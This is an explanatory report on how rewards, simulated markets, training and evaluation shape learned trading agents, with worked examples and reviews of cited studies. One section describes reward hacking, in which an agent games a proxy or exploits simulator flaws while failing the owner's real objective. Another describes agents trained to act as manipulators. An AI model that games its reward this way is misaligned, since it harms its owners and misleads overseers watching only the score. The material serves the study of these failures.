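# How proxy objectives and training setups shape the behaviour of learned trading agents

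## What a learned trading agent is and what fixes its behaviour

A learned trading agent is a program that buys and sells financial assets by a rule produced through training, rather than one written by a person as in an ordinary trading program. The developers choose a number for the program to maximise, a market for it to practise in, an algorithm to adjust the program, and a test for selecting the version they will use. The trading rule results from these choices. The developers' intended objective is what they want the agent to achieve, usually something like lawful profit at a tolerable risk, and the rule is not guaranteed to serve it. An agent can reach an excellent score in training and then lose money on the exchange, or make money there in a way that its owner or the public would not accept.

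### Orders, prices and positions

Most modern exchanges run on a limit order book, a central record of all outstanding offers to buy and sell an asset (Moret and Lillo, 2026, *Deep Learning of Robust Market Making under Regime-Switching Order Flow*). A limit order sets a price and waits in the book. A market order trades immediately against the waiting orders. The bid is the highest price a waiting buyer offers, the ask is the lowest price a waiting seller accepts, and the spread is the gap between them. If the bid is $99.98 and the ask is $100.02, the spread is 4 cents and the mid-price, halfway between the two, is $100. A trader who uses market orders to buy 100 shares at the ask and immediately sell them at the bid loses $4, although the mid-price has not moved. Exchanges usually fill the orders with the best price first and, at each price, the oldest order first, so an order at the back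 of a long queue may never trade.

A trader's position is the signed amount of an asset they hold. A position of +100 shares makes money when the price rises, and one of −100 shares (a short position) makes money when it falls. Traders tend to call a position inventory when it builds up from filling other people's orders. Transaction costs are everything a trader pays to trade, mainly the spread and fees. Market impact is the change in price that the agent's own trading causes. For example, a large market order to buy uses up the cheapest offers in the book and raises the ask, so the next purchase costs more.

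### The reinforcement-learning loop

Many learned trading agents are trained with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the scores its actions receive. At each step, the agent observes a state, chooses an action, and gets a score called the reward. The environment, meaning the historical data or simulated market in which it trades, then moves on to the next state. The agent's policy is the rule that maps what it observes to an order or a position.

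*Financial Trading as a Game* (Huang, 2018) is an early and clear example, in which an agent traded currencies every fifteen minutes. The state was a list of 198 numbers: three for the time, 192 for recent price and volume changes in twelve currency pairs, and three for the agent's current position. The action was a target position of −1, 0 or +1 unit, with one unit equal to 100,000 of the currency. The reward was the logarithm of the ratio of the account's new value to its old value, after a charge for the spread whenever the position changed.

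As an example of one step, with invented prices, suppose the account holds 100,000 dollars and no euros, and the agent chooses +1. The euro opens at 1.1000 dollars and closes the quarter-hour at 1.1010, so the position gains 100 dollars. The purchase costs 80 cents at the spread in Huang's main simulation, which leaves the account at 100,099.20 dollars. The reward is ln(1.000992), or about 0.00099. It would have been about −0.00101 if the agent had chosen −1, and zero if it had chosen 0.

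Training does not maximise this one reward. It maximises the expected discounted return,

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀ is the reward at the current step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. Huang set γ to 0.99. That looks patient, but a day contains 96 quarter-hours, and 0.99 to the power 96 is about 0.38. A gain one day ahead counts for 38% of an immediate one, and a gain five trading days ahead for less than 1%. A trade that pays off only after a month hardly registers, and this follows from a setting that looks like a technicality.

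Huang also assumed zero market impact, meaning that the agent's trades do not affect prices. This is convenient because one observed price is then enough to calculate the reward for all three actions, and it is acceptable for small trades in heavily traded currencies. But an agent trained in such a market cannot learn to spread out a large order to reduce its impact, or to move prices for its own benefit.

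### Three tasks with different rewards

Huang's agent takes positions. It decides whether to own the asset, and it profits when the price moves in its favour. A second common task is execution, where someone else has already made the trading decision. A pension fund, for example, may have decided to sell a million shares by the close, leaving the agent to decide only when to sell them and in what portions. Selling quickly pushes the price down, but selling slowly exposes the fund to market moves in the meantime. Because the agent did not make the decision to sell, it should be judged by how well it limits the cost of carrying out that decision, rather than by ordinary profit. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *AFM publishes market watch on algorithmic trading* (2023), the Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, also distinguishes execution algorithms, which carry out an order without taking the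 trading decision, from trading algorithms, which can take that decision themselves.

A market maker keeps limit orders on both sides of the book and earns the spread when buyers and sellers arrive in turn. Fast algorithmic firms had taken over this business on most venues by the late 2000s (Aldridge, 2026, *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*). The danger for a market maker is building up inventory, because if only buyers come, it keeps selling, ends up with a growing short position, and loses money as the price climbs. Moret and Lillo therefore reward their agent for the margin on each completed trade and subtract a penalty that grows with the square of its inventory.

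Whether a behaviour is good depends on the agent's task. Holding 500 shares all afternoon may be right for an agent that takes positions. An execution agent that still has to sell those shares hasn't finished its job, and for a market maker, holding them is the main risk of market making.

### Proxy objectives, Goodhart's law and reward hacking

Developers want a trading agent to make a lawful profit at a tolerable risk, but a program cannot receive that goal as a number every fifteen minutes. They therefore use a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that stands in for the intended one, either in the reward or in the test that selects the agent. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a proxy tends to stop tracking the intended objective once somebody optimises the proxy hard. Reward hacking is the case where a trained agent scores well on the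 proxy objective and badly on the intended one.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Two reward functions form a hackable pair if they rank some two policies, π and π′, in opposite orders. That is, J₁(π) < J₁(π′) while J₂(π) > J₂(π′), where J₁ and J₂ are the expected discounted returns under the two reward functions.

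Suppose the proxy is profit before costs and the owner wants profit after costs. A calm policy earns 10 and pays 2 in costs, while a hectic one earns 12 and pays 9. The hectic policy scores higher on the proxy, 12 to 10, but leaves the owner with a profit of 3 instead of 8. This pair of objectives is hackable, and any training process that moves the agent from the calm policy to the hectic one improves its score while making it worse for the owner.

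Skalse and colleagues proved that if the agent may choose from all possible policies, including ones that act partly at random, two rewards are safe from this problem only when one of them is constant and so teaches the agent nothing. This definition of safety is strict, because a single bad pair of policies rules it out, whether or not training would ever move the agent from one to the other. For any finite set of policies, useful pairs of rewards that meet the definition do exist. Skalse and colleagues also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. In some experiments of this kind, the proxy score and the true score rise together for a while, then the true score collapses while the proxy keeps climbing, so an owner who watches only the proxy sees steady progress.

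*AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates cases in which the reward itself is flawed from cases in which the reward is reasonable but the learning environment has a flaw. For example, a trading simulator might fill every limit order as soon as the price touches it, ignoring the orders ahead of it in the queue. An agent with a sensible reward, profit after costs, could then profit from trades that no exchange would have given it. Developers would need to repair the simulator, because rewriting the reward would not help. The boundary is fuzzy, since reward and environment together define the task, but the distinction helps developers decide where to look first.

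### When the reward is right and the agent still fails

Training can also fail to find the behaviour that a correct reward favours. *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough* (Wong and Campajola, 2026) isolates this case using a trading game that mathematicians had already solved. In the game, a broker takes over orders from clients, some of whom know more than the broker does, and trades away the resulting inventory on the open market. Because the solution is known, Wong and Campajola knew the best action at every moment and could derive the reward from the broker's true payoff and check it numerically.

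Wong and Campajola then trained agents for four million steps each with PPO, a widely used algorithm that improves a policy in small increments. With no random client orders in the game, the simpler of two network designs came close to the known solution. With random client orders, the known solution earned 0.13 on average, the simpler PPO agent −7.06, and a version with memory −39.19. The networks were probably large enough, because in the game without random orders both designs learned to imitate the correct action when the researchers supplied it. A more likely cause of the poor results is the part of the system that estimates future reward. When the researchers compared its ranking of two nearby actions with full simulations in 120 situations, it picked the better action 51.7% of the time, which is close to chance.

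An agent can also learn behaviour that suits its training market but fails when the market changes. Moret and Lillo trained a market maker in a simulated order book where buy and sell orders were equally likely. In that market, it earned more than a standard formula from mathematical finance, with similar variability in its results. They then tested it in a market with long runs of one-sided trading, where the share of buy orders could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. The agent's inventory repeatedly hit its hard limit of eight units. Its average profit shrank as the runs grew longer and eventually became a loss. A heavier inventory penalty reduced the decline but did not stop it.

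A new agent, trained in the changing market with the same form of reward, restored a positive average. Its two extra inputs were an estimate of the current direction of trading and a measure of how exposed its own waiting orders were. The researchers also raised its discount factor and doubled the number of training episodes, so we cannot tell from the comparison which change caused the improvement, though it did not require a different form of reward.

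These failures produce different patterns of scores. An agent trained on the wrong reward scores well on that reward and badly on the intended objective. An agent whose training failed scores badly on both, although this is hard to notice in a real market because nobody knows the best possible score. An agent whose market has changed scored well on both until the change.

### Four things to state before describing an agent

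Four things determine what an agent does: the environment, the reward, the training procedure (the learning algorithm with its settings and random choices) and the evaluation, which selects one version for use. An invented example shows why all four matter. Over some period, an agent could buy once and hold, making two trades and gaining 100 before costs, with a largest drawdown (the fall in the account's value from its previous peak) of 40. It could trade in and out fifty times, making a hundred trades and gaining 150 before costs, with a largest drawdown of 10. It could also stay out of the market and earn nothing.

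| Environment: cost per trade | Reward | Training | Evaluation picks | Resulting behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Profit | Full run | Highest reward | Trades in and out (150 against 100) |
| 1 | Profit | Full run | Highest reward | Buys and holds (98 against 50) |
| 1 | Profit minus twice the largest drawdown | Full run | Highest reward | Trades in and out (30 against 18) |
| 1 | Profit minus twice the largest drawdown | Stopped early | Highest reward | Stays out (0) |
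| 1 | Profit minus twice the largest drawdown | Full run | Highest profit | Buys and holds (98 against 50) |

In the fourth row, the agent's early random trades cost more than they earn, and the best version so far has stopped trading. In the last row, copies of the agent, called checkpoints, were saved during training, and the copy selected using the test buys and holds. We can't say whether the agent will trade often or hold its positions until the first four columns are filled in.

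In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026) put three kinds of agent into one environment and gave each kind its own reward, meant to produce a rational trader, a manipulator and a follower of the crowd. They trained each kind with two algorithms. In a pilot on hourly prices of three cryptocurrencies, the crowd-followers had the most frequent but shortest episodes of stress, and the manipulators had the fewest but most persistent. This is good evidence that the reward matters when the environment is held fixed, but results from three coins and one environment give only weak support for conclusions about manipulators in general.

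Market rules can matter even when the traders learn nothing. Aldridge's survey describes a 1993 experiment by Gode and Sunder in which programs bid at random, with only a ban on loss-making trades. These programs allocated goods almost as efficiently as human traders did, but random programs without the ban did not.

### How far such agents are in use

As of late 2026, supervised prediction, in which a model learns from past examples to forecast a price and other code decides what to do with the forecast, is well established. In 2023 the AFM examined machine learning at trading firms under its supervision and found several using such models on a large scale, mostly to predict prices from the order book. The models were part of algorithms that could take only limited actions. The AFM's *AI in the Dutch Asset Management Sector* (2026) reports that 53% of 323 surveyed institutions used some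 form of AI or intended to within a year. Firms that trade with their own money used it to forecast prices and optimise their strategies.

Reinforcement learning is much harder to find. The AFM came across none in 2023. One public example is a Nasdaq order type based on reinforcement learning, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission has approved, according to the trade site LiquidityFinder. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, respondents from across financial services reported wider use of generative and agentic AI than of either supervised or reinforcement learning. The survey covers far more than trading, so it does not show how many reinforcement-learning agents place orders.

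Language models often do not trade directly. *Next-gen FX* (Parsons, 2026) reports that banks use them to build bots that answer clients' requests for currency prices. The models help make the bots, but it is unclear who or what sets the prices. The asset manager Acadian combines AI-driven execution with human oversight, according to *AI Expands Scope of Buy-Side Trading* (Lyudvig, 2026). Human traders interviewed for *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) said that the risk of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships would keep them in work for a while, though they have an interest in saying so.

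Crypto markets are moving faster. Bots already trade on crypto exchanges, and *Who's trading your crypto?* (Ang, 2026) quotes an industry forecast, from the head of the analytics firm Nansen, that trading through agents will be the norm by 2028. The retail broker Robinhood also has AI agents for ordinary investors, though *Robinhood's AI Agents Won't Help You Beat the Market* (Advisor Perspectives, 2026) argues that they will not give those investors an edge.

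## Choosing the reward

Most rewards for trading agents combine a measure of profit with a penalty for something the owner dislikes, such as erratic returns, a falling account balance, frequent trading or a large inventory. The choice of formula can reverse the ranking of two policies even when the market and the learning algorithm stay the same.

### Three policies, three different winners

Suppose an agent could learn one of three policies. Over five periods, policy A returns +10, −8, +12, −6 and +9%. Policy B returns +2, +2, −1, +2 and +2%. Policy C never trades.

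| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total return | 16.1% | 7.2% | 0% |
| Maximum drawdown | 8% | 1% | 0% |
| Mean return per period | 3.4% | 1.4% | 0% |
| Standard deviation | 8.6% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Sharpe ratio (risk-free rate of zero) | 0.40 | 1.17 | Undefined |

A reward equal to total profit favours A, and the Sharpe ratio favours B. An agent that learns only to avoid drawdowns should settle on C, which never trades and so has no drawdown. A developer who wants a compromise might use profit minus λ times the maximum drawdown, where λ sets the weight of the penalty. A then scores 16.13 − 8λ, B scores 7.16 − λ, and C scores zero. A scores highest when λ is below about 1.28, B when λ is between about 1.28 and 7.16, and C when λ is higher still.

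In a real project, nobody has this table before training. The developer sets λ without knowing where the switches are, and learns from the agent's behaviour which side of them λ is on.

### Profit and log return

The simplest reward is the change in the account's value after costs, Eₜ − Eₜ₋₁. Dividing this by Eₜ₋₁ gives the percentage return, and ln(Eₜ/Eₜ₋₁) gives the log return, which Huang's currency agent used. Percentage and log returns are nearly identical for moves of a fraction of a per cent, but they differ substantially for large ones. For example, a bet of the whole account with an equal chance of gaining 50% or losing 40% has an average percentage return of +5%, so an agent that maximises percentage returns should accept it every time. But one win and one loss leave the account at 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of its starting value. The average log return is −0.053, so an agent that maximises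 log returns should refuse the bet.

None of these rewards includes a separate penalty for drawdowns, so in a rising market they can favour simply buying and holding. *PPO-HRAP* (Duong and Huynh, 2026) trained an agent on SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index, using data from 2010 to 2017 and the log return as its reward. Over 2020–2022 the agent returned 17.60% with a maximum drawdown of 34.10%, exactly the same as buying and holding the fund, so the training gave its owner no advantage.

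### Mean minus variance, and the differential Sharpe ratio

A common way to penalise risk is to use the reward μ − kσ², where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of recent returns and k is the weight on variance. With returns written as decimals, A scores higher than B in the example when k is below about 2.8, and B scores higher than C when k is below about 97. Unexpected gains also raise the variance, so A's +12% return adds as much to the penalty as a return equally far below the mean would.

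Risk-adjusted rewards need a window of past returns. Bertašius (2025), in *The use of Reinforcement Learning in Algorithmic Trading*, used the last 100. Each trade then slightly affects a hundred later rewards, and the learning algorithm has to work out which trades raised or lowered the reward.

John Moody and Matthew Saffell proposed a way around this in the late 1990s. Their differential Sharpe ratio scores each step by how much the newest return changes a running Sharpe ratio. The derivation, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Factor Investment* (2025) also follows, goes like this:

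1. Keep a running average M of returns and a running average Q of squared returns. When a return R arrives, M moves by η(R − M) and Q moves by η(R² − Q), where η is a small number such as 0.01.
2. The variance is Q − M², so the running Sharpe ratio is S = M/√(Q − M²).
3. For small η, the new Sharpe ratio is roughly the old one plus η times D, where D is the rate at which S changes with η. D becomes the reward.
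4. S changes with M at the rate Q/(Q − M²)^(3/2), and with Q at the rate −M/[2(Q − M²)^(3/2)]. Multiplying each rate by the matching change and adding them gives

D = [Q(R − M) − ½M(R² − Q)] / (Q − M²)^(3/2).

M and Q on the right are the values before the new return. If z is the number of standard deviations by which R exceeds the running mean, the formula simplifies to D = z − ½S(z² − 1).

The simpler form shows that the reward falls once a gain is large enough. Suppose the running mean is 1% and the standard deviation 2%, so S is 0.5. A return of 1% earns a reward of 0.25, and a return of 5% earns the maximum, 1.25. A return of 9% earns 0.25, and a return of 12% earns −1.81, the same as a loss of 2%. The better the record so far, the smaller the gain at which the reward starts to fall. If the running mean is negative, the squared term changes sign and extreme returns earn high rewards,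 even when they are very large losses.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning in Factor Investment* also uses a downside version, which divides the average return by the root mean square of the losses alone, so a large gain no longer lowers the score. B still scores higher, at 3.13 to A's 0.76.

### Drawdown and turnover penalties

A drawdown penalty can apply to the full drawdown at every step or only to increases in it. Suppose an account falls 10% below its peak and stays there for 20 days. Penalizing the full drawdown each day adds up to 200 percentage points, and the agent can't stop the penalty by selling everything, because the account would still be below its peak. Penalizing only increases adds up to 10 points. Duong and Huynh used the first form for a comparison agent, whose reward was log return minus λ times the current drawdown. They penalized their own agent only for increases, and more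 heavily when the VIX, an index of expected market volatility, was above its recent average. *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* (2026) subtracts the square of each increase from a differential Sharpe ratio.

The strength of a penalty depends on the scale of the other reward terms as well as on its own coefficient. *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions* (2026) defines the profit term as the change in wealth as a share of starting wealth, times 0.0001, and the penalty as 0.1 times the squared drawdown. Taking the formula as printed, a one-day gain of 1% adds 0.000001 to the reward, while a drawdown of 10% subtracts 0.001 on each day it lasts, which is a thousand times more.

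A turnover penalty subtracts β|wₜ − wₜ₋₁| from the reward, where w is the share of the account in the asset. Trading costs already reduce profit, so the penalty is an extra charge, which may be worth having if the simulator understates those costs. It does not guarantee that the agent will trade rarely. Duong and Huynh charged their agent a simulated cost of 0.1% of each change in position plus a penalty of 0.15%, and it still turned over the equivalent of its whole portfolio 51 times in three years. At 0.1% each time, the trading costs come to about 5% of the account. Aldridge and colleagues reversed the sign of the term for their manipulator, rewarding it for every change in position.

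### Rewards for market makers

The usual inventory penalty for market makers is φq² per step, where q is the inventory and φ sets the severity. Going from q units to q + 1 adds φ(2q + 1) to the penalty at each step. If a unit earns a margin of 5 cents and φ is half a cent, an agent that expects to hold each unit for one step should accept a fifth unit, which adds 4.5 cents, and refuse a sixth, which adds 5.5. If it expects to wait five steps for a buyer, it should stop at one unit. The same φ can therefore lead an agent to hold more or less inventory depending on how fast trades arrive in the simulator.

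Spooner and colleagues proposed another approach in 2018, asymmetrically dampened profit, which cuts the reward for price moves that happen to favour the agent's inventory. Sadighian (2020), in *Extending Deep Reinforcement Learning Frameworks in Cryptocurrency Market Making*, adapted it as

r = min(0, ηU) + realised profit + half the spread on each filled order,

where U is the inventory times the percentage change in the mid-price and η is now a dampening factor, set at 0.35. Suppose the agent holds two units. If the price rises 1%, U is +2% and the first term is zero. If the price falls 1%, the first term is −0.7%. In a market equally likely to do either, holding inventory costs 0.35% per step on average, so the agent should hold it only when it expects to earn more than that from the spread.

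### Experiments that vary the reward

Sadighian compared this reward with six others. The agents traded Bitcoin contracts on the exchange BitMEX, with eight days of data for training and thirty for testing. Sadighian tested all 168 combinations of the seven rewards, two learning algorithms, six sets of inputs and two definitions of a time step, and reported one result for each without stating the number of seeds.

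| Reward at each step | Profitable runs out of 24 | Worst and best return |
|---|---|---|
| Unrealised profit (U) | 0 | −56.5%, −0.9% |
| U plus realised profit | 7 | −33.0%, 11.0% |
| Asymmetrically dampened profit | 2 | −39.0%, 8.3% |
| Dampened profit with a cap on realised gains and no half-spread bonus | 6 | −38.4%, 11.9% |
| Change in realised profit only | 6 | −39.7%, 8.7% |
| Trade completion: +1 for a gain of at least 0.15%, −1 for a loss of at least 0.075%, otherwise the realised profit | 11 | −32.5%, 17.6% |
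| Differential Sharpe ratio | 6 | −38.1%, 12.2% |

The reward in the first row failed most clearly. Agents with this reward often used market orders, held positions briefly and lost money to fees in all 24 runs. The reward didn't discourage this because it included only unrealised profit, and Sadighian deducted fees from realised profit. Agents with the fifth reward instead held both winning and losing positions for a long time, because an open loss doesn't reduce that reward until the agent closes the trade. Discounting also reduces the weight of any loss the agent postpones.

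Trade completion did best, but it treats a loss of 0.075% and a loss of 10% alike. That is odd for a market maker on a day such as 19 January 2020, when Bitcoin fell more than 5% in under 200 seconds and every agent in the study lost between 5% and 10%. The table is weaker evidence on profit than on behaviour. With trade completion, the same algorithm and the same time step, changing only the inputs moved the return from −32.5% to +17.6%, a larger difference than most of those between rewards. Only one of the 168 runs beat buying and holding Bitcoin, which returned 16.25%.

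Bertašius used five seeds and kept the euro–dollar data, the inputs and the learning algorithm fixed. Rewarding profit gave an average return of 9.27% and a Sharpe ratio of 1.14. The best risk-adjusted reward, based on the Sortino ratio (which counts only losses as risk), did worse even on risk-adjusted performance, with an average return of 2.17% and a Sharpe ratio of 0.30. Its average drawdown was also larger (about 1,001 against 765 in account currency), although the thesis concludes that risk-adjusted rewards lowered drawdowns. All these results are probably too optimistic, since Bertašius appears to have selected the best checkpoint on the same episode used for testing.

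Duong and Huynh also used five seeds, but some of their figures conflict. With seed 42, the agent penalised for its current drawdown had a maximum drawdown of 9.5%. The average over five seeds, including 42, is 35.5%, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points. Five numbers that include 9.5 cannot have that average and standard deviation. The profit-only agent's figures agree across seeds, so the finding that it resembles buying and holding is more reliable.

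Ratshikombo and Ghaziasgar (2026) trained agents on data from the British FTSE index, changed only the reward, and tested them on other share indices. Profit rewards led to aggressive trading and variable results. Risk-aware rewards and sparse ones, which are zero at most steps, gave steadier policies with smaller drawdowns. Their abstract doesn't give the size of the effect. The result for sparse rewards is hard to reconcile with Sadighian's, where a sparse reward led to speculation, although Sadighian studied a different task, market making.

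In at least one case, changing the reward made little difference. *MLP-Initialized Reinforcement Learning for Exit Timing in SPX Short-Straddle Portfolios* (2026) describes an agent that decides when to close a bet, made by selling two options, that a share index will stay calm. Across four versions of the reward, each run with five seeds, average returns ranged from 34.3% to 36.8% and Sharpe ratios from 1.63 to 1.68. Removing the penalty for extreme losses raised the average maximum drawdown only from 4.00% to 4.16%. The reward probably had less influence on the agent's behaviour because the agent started from a network already trained on labelled examples and decided only when to exit.

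### When the agent stops trading

Policy C is more than a curiosity. Aldridge and colleagues gave all three of their traders the same base reward,

r = (eR − c|Δe|)/σ − λ × e in a market crash,

where e is the share invested, between 0 and 1, R is the next return, c is the trading cost and σ is recent volatility. The rational trader also paid penalties for volatility and turnover. The follower of the crowd received a bonus of κ × (e − 0.5) when prices had been rising and the reverse when they had been falling, whether or not this made money. On two of the three coins, one of the two learning algorithms taught the rational trader to hold nothing at all. Aldridge and colleagues blame a strong volatility penalty. But on one of those coins the other algorithm learned to trade under the same reward, so the penalty cannot be the whole explanation.

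Where the rational traders did trade, their returns were the most volatile of the three kinds, despite the penalty. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the reward, because the manipulator also had a shorter discount horizon. The paper is also inconsistent about the number of runs, reporting an average over five seeds in one place and a single run per configuration in another.

Nand and Guney (2026), in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning Market Making*, ran into the same problem in a simulated stock market. They trained their first agent to maximise profit, but it went through long periods of exactly zero reward. They infer that it had set its bid and ask so far apart that nobody traded with it. They then added penalties for inventory above one threshold and cash below another. The agent trained with these penalties earned more and usually quoted a narrower spread.

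The new penalty terms cannot make trading score better than doing nothing, because an agent that starts within both thresholds and never trades incurs no penalty. They more likely helped the training process find a profitable policy that would also have scored better than doing nothing under the old loss. The result could also be due to chance, as Nand and Guney do not report the number of seeds.

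### Composite rewards and their weights

Srivastava, Aryan and Singh (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading*, argue that a single measure invites reward hacking and that a weighted sum is safer. Their reward is

w₁ × annual return − w₂ × downside risk + w₃ × differential return + w₄ × Treynor ratio.

The differential return is the average return above a benchmark, divided by beta, which measures how strongly the portfolio moves with the market. The Treynor ratio is the annual return above the risk-free rate, also divided by beta. An advantage of separate terms is that the owner can raise w₂ to make the agent more cautious without changing anything else. The owner must also specify how much return a given amount of risk is worth.

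But the four terms overlap. Three of them rise with the average return, so giving all four equal weight does not give return and risk equal weight. Dividing by beta also lets the agent raise its Treynor ratio by lowering beta, even if its return falls. With a risk-free rate of zero, a portfolio that returns 12% with a beta of 1 has a Treynor ratio of 0.12, while one that returns 3% with a beta of 0.1 has a ratio of 0.30. To show that the reward stays within bounds, Srivastava and colleagues assume that beta is at least about 0.3, but the agent chooses its own positions and can bring beta as close to zero as it likes by holding mostly cash.

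The weights then become another proxy. Srivastava and colleagues search over a grid of weights that sum to one. Such a grid has 286 combinations in steps of 0.1, and the developer needs another measure to choose between them, so must still decide what good trading is. The researchers report a peak gain of 42% on Nvidia shares against 38% for rival strategies, but they cannot show that combining the terms helped, because they give no results for different weights and no comparison with a single-term reward in the same market.

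*Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading* (Saidd, 2026) comes closer to a test. The full reward has eleven terms, including profit after costs (weight 1), drawdown (0.05), trading costs (0.10) and forced liquidation (2), so trading costs count twice. Saidd added the terms in stages, from profit alone (r1) to all eleven (r7), using hourly euro–dollar prices.

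| Reward | Return | Maximum drawdown | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 (profit only) | 27.8% | 10.5% | 0.41 |
| r2 | 12.2% | 8.6% | 0.24 |
| r3 | 41.2% | 5.4% | 0.64 |
| r4 | 43.2% | 5.7% | 0.69 |
| r5 | 41.7% | 4.1% | 0.59 |
| r6 | 24.6% | 7.7% | 0.41 |
| r7 (all eleven terms) | 57.1% | 2.3% | 0.77 |

Saidd reads the zigzag as a sign that the terms interact, but with a single seed, some of it may be luck in training. These are results on the training data, where an agent trained well on profit alone should earn about as much as any agent can. The r7 agent earned twice as much as the r1 agent, so the r1 training run must have fallen well short of the best policy for its own reward.

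Penalising a behaviour may not reduce it. The full reward penalises adding to a losing position by 0.12 and adding to a winning one by 0.05. The r7 agent nevertheless added to losing positions more than the r1 agent did, with an average depth of 0.169 compared with 0.121. Saidd logs every reward term at every step, so a developer can notice such effects. Extra reward terms like these can change which policy is best, unless they take a form called potential-based shaping.

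Bertašius compared five kinds of reward. The agent trained on a weighted reward, which combined profit with penalties for risk, costs and drawdown, had the smallest average drawdown, about 396. It returned 6.58% and made 959 trades despite the penalty for costs, compared with 9.27% and 186 trades for the agent trained on profit alone. Its results worsened after about thirty training episodes. An owner who cares most about drawdown might accept the lower return, but should be aware of the extra trading.

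*Multi-objective reward generalization* (Cornalba, Disselkamp and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm that trains an agent to handle different rewards and discount factors, so the reward doesn't have to be fixed before training. An owner could then compare several compromises between objectives, but would still have to choose one.

### Constraints instead of penalties

The alternative is to maximise profit subject to a limit, such as a maximum drawdown of 5%. In the example with three policies, this selects B without the owner having to decide how much profit a point of drawdown is worth. A limit of 5% is also easier to discuss with a risk manager than a λ of 3.

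Training algorithms often enforce such a limit by adjusting λ automatically, a technique called Lagrangian optimisation. Suppose λ starts at zero and, after each round, rises by 0.1 for every percentage point of drawdown above 5 or falls by 0.1 for every point below. The agent first learns A, whose drawdown of 8% raises λ by 0.3. After five rounds λ is 1.5 and the agent switches to B. B's drawdown of 1% lowers λ to 1.1, and the agent goes back to A. The two policies keep alternating, and the average drawdown approaches 5% although A breaks the limit every time the agent uses it. A developer who wants the limit to hold in every run has to check the final policy as well as the average. *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions* makes clear that its drawdown agent has a fixed penalty in its reward, without this adjustment, although the name on the agent's files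 suggests constrained training.

A stricter method removes forbidden actions, so the agent cannot take them whatever the reward, provided the code is correct. Saidd's simulator blocks trades that would exceed the available margin, caps borrowing at thirty times the account's own money, and excludes illegal actions both when the agent explores and when it estimates future reward. Sadighian's market makers could hold no more than ten filled orders.

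Limits on actions can change behaviour more than penalties do. When Saidd cut the agent's available actions from ten to three, the maximum drawdown fell from 2.3% to 0.3% and the return fell from 57.1% to 33.2%. But in another set of runs, removing only the actions that add to a position turned a gain of 13.1% into a loss of 16.5%. These are again single runs on training data, so they show that the choice of limits matters but not which limits are best.

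Hard limits work on things the agent controls, such as its position, its borrowing and the size of its orders. They can't directly cap drawdown, because prices can jump before the agent can sell. The owner has to convert a drawdown limit into a position limit. For example, if the account may lose at most 5% in a day and the owner guesses that the asset could fall by up to 20%, the agent may invest no more than a quarter of the account.

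## Building the market the agent trains in

A trading agent learns from what happens after it places an order, so its training market has to respond to that order realistically. Developers can't get the correct response directly from historical data because, as *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2019) points out, nobody can know how a real market would have moved if a particular order had never arrived.

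### What happens when the agent trades

An order has a direct market impact when it uses up offers in the book, and an indirect impact when other traders see the trade and change their own orders. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025), many reinforcement-learning studies of execution include only direct impact or none at all.

The simplest training market is a replay of historical prices, like the one Huang's currency agent used. The next price is the recorded one regardless of what the agent did, so this market has neither kind of impact.

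A more detailed simulator replays order-book data, feeding a recorded stream of orders and cancellations into a working order book that also takes the agent's orders. A large order now gets progressively worse prices, but the recorded orders still arrive exactly as they did on the original day. *Mixture-of-Experts for Cryptocurrency Order Execution* (2026), which replays recorded order books, acknowledges that its market lacks feedback from other traders.

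The alternative is to fill the market with programmed traders that can react. *ABIDES* (Byrd and Hybinette, 2019) introduced an open-source simulator of this kind, which can run tens of thousands of traders and give each its own delay in reaching the exchange. Balch and colleagues used ABIDES to compare the two approaches. For the replay, they used an hour of real data with 86,615 events and placed a market order to buy twice the quantity available at the best ask, repeating this 100 times from different starting moments. The price jumped and then drifted back towards its recorded path, because the recorded orders contained no reaction to the purchase.

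The researchers then placed a large order in a market of 100 simple traders, each with a noisy estimate of the asset's value. They ran every simulation twice with the same seed, once with the order and once without, and measured the order's impact as the difference between the two prices. This time the price settled at a new level. The traders' holdings had changed, which changed what they would pay for more shares, and some of them accepted the new market price instead of holding out for a better one. Because the two experiments used orders of different sizes, it is more useful to compare the shapes of the price responses than their sizes. A lasting shift agrees better with existing models of impact, but its size here depends on how the researchers programmed the traders. The other traders can also be learning agents, which raises separate questions about coordination.

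A faster simulator gives an agent more practice, which is valuable because market data are noisy, but it doesn't make the simulated market more realistic. In *JAX-LOB*, Frey, Li and colleagues (2023) built an order-book simulator that runs thousands of books in parallel on a graphics processor. Training ran at 550 steps a second, compared with 74 for a similar simulator on ordinary processors. But they fed the simulator recorded orders, which leaves out indirect impact, meaning other traders' reactions to the agent's orders. The simulator can also process orders from programmed traders.

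Queue-reactive models estimate from data how often each kind of order arrives when the order book is in a given state, for example when traders are bidding for far more shares than are on offer. The agent's trades change the state and so change which orders are likely to come next. Generative models are trained on recorded orders to predict the next one, much as a language model predicts the next word, and a matching engine executes the orders they produce. The agent's orders become part of the sequence the model predicts from. In *TradeFM* (2026), inserted buy orders raised the price and inserted sell orders lowered it. *M3* (2026) uses a similar model to estimate the impact of large orders.

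| Training market | What happens after a large purchase | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of prices | Nothing changes | Every size trades at the same price |
| Replay of order-book data | The agent pays worse prices, but later orders stay the same | Other traders never react |
| Programmed traders | Traders react according to their rules | The rules may be unrealistic |
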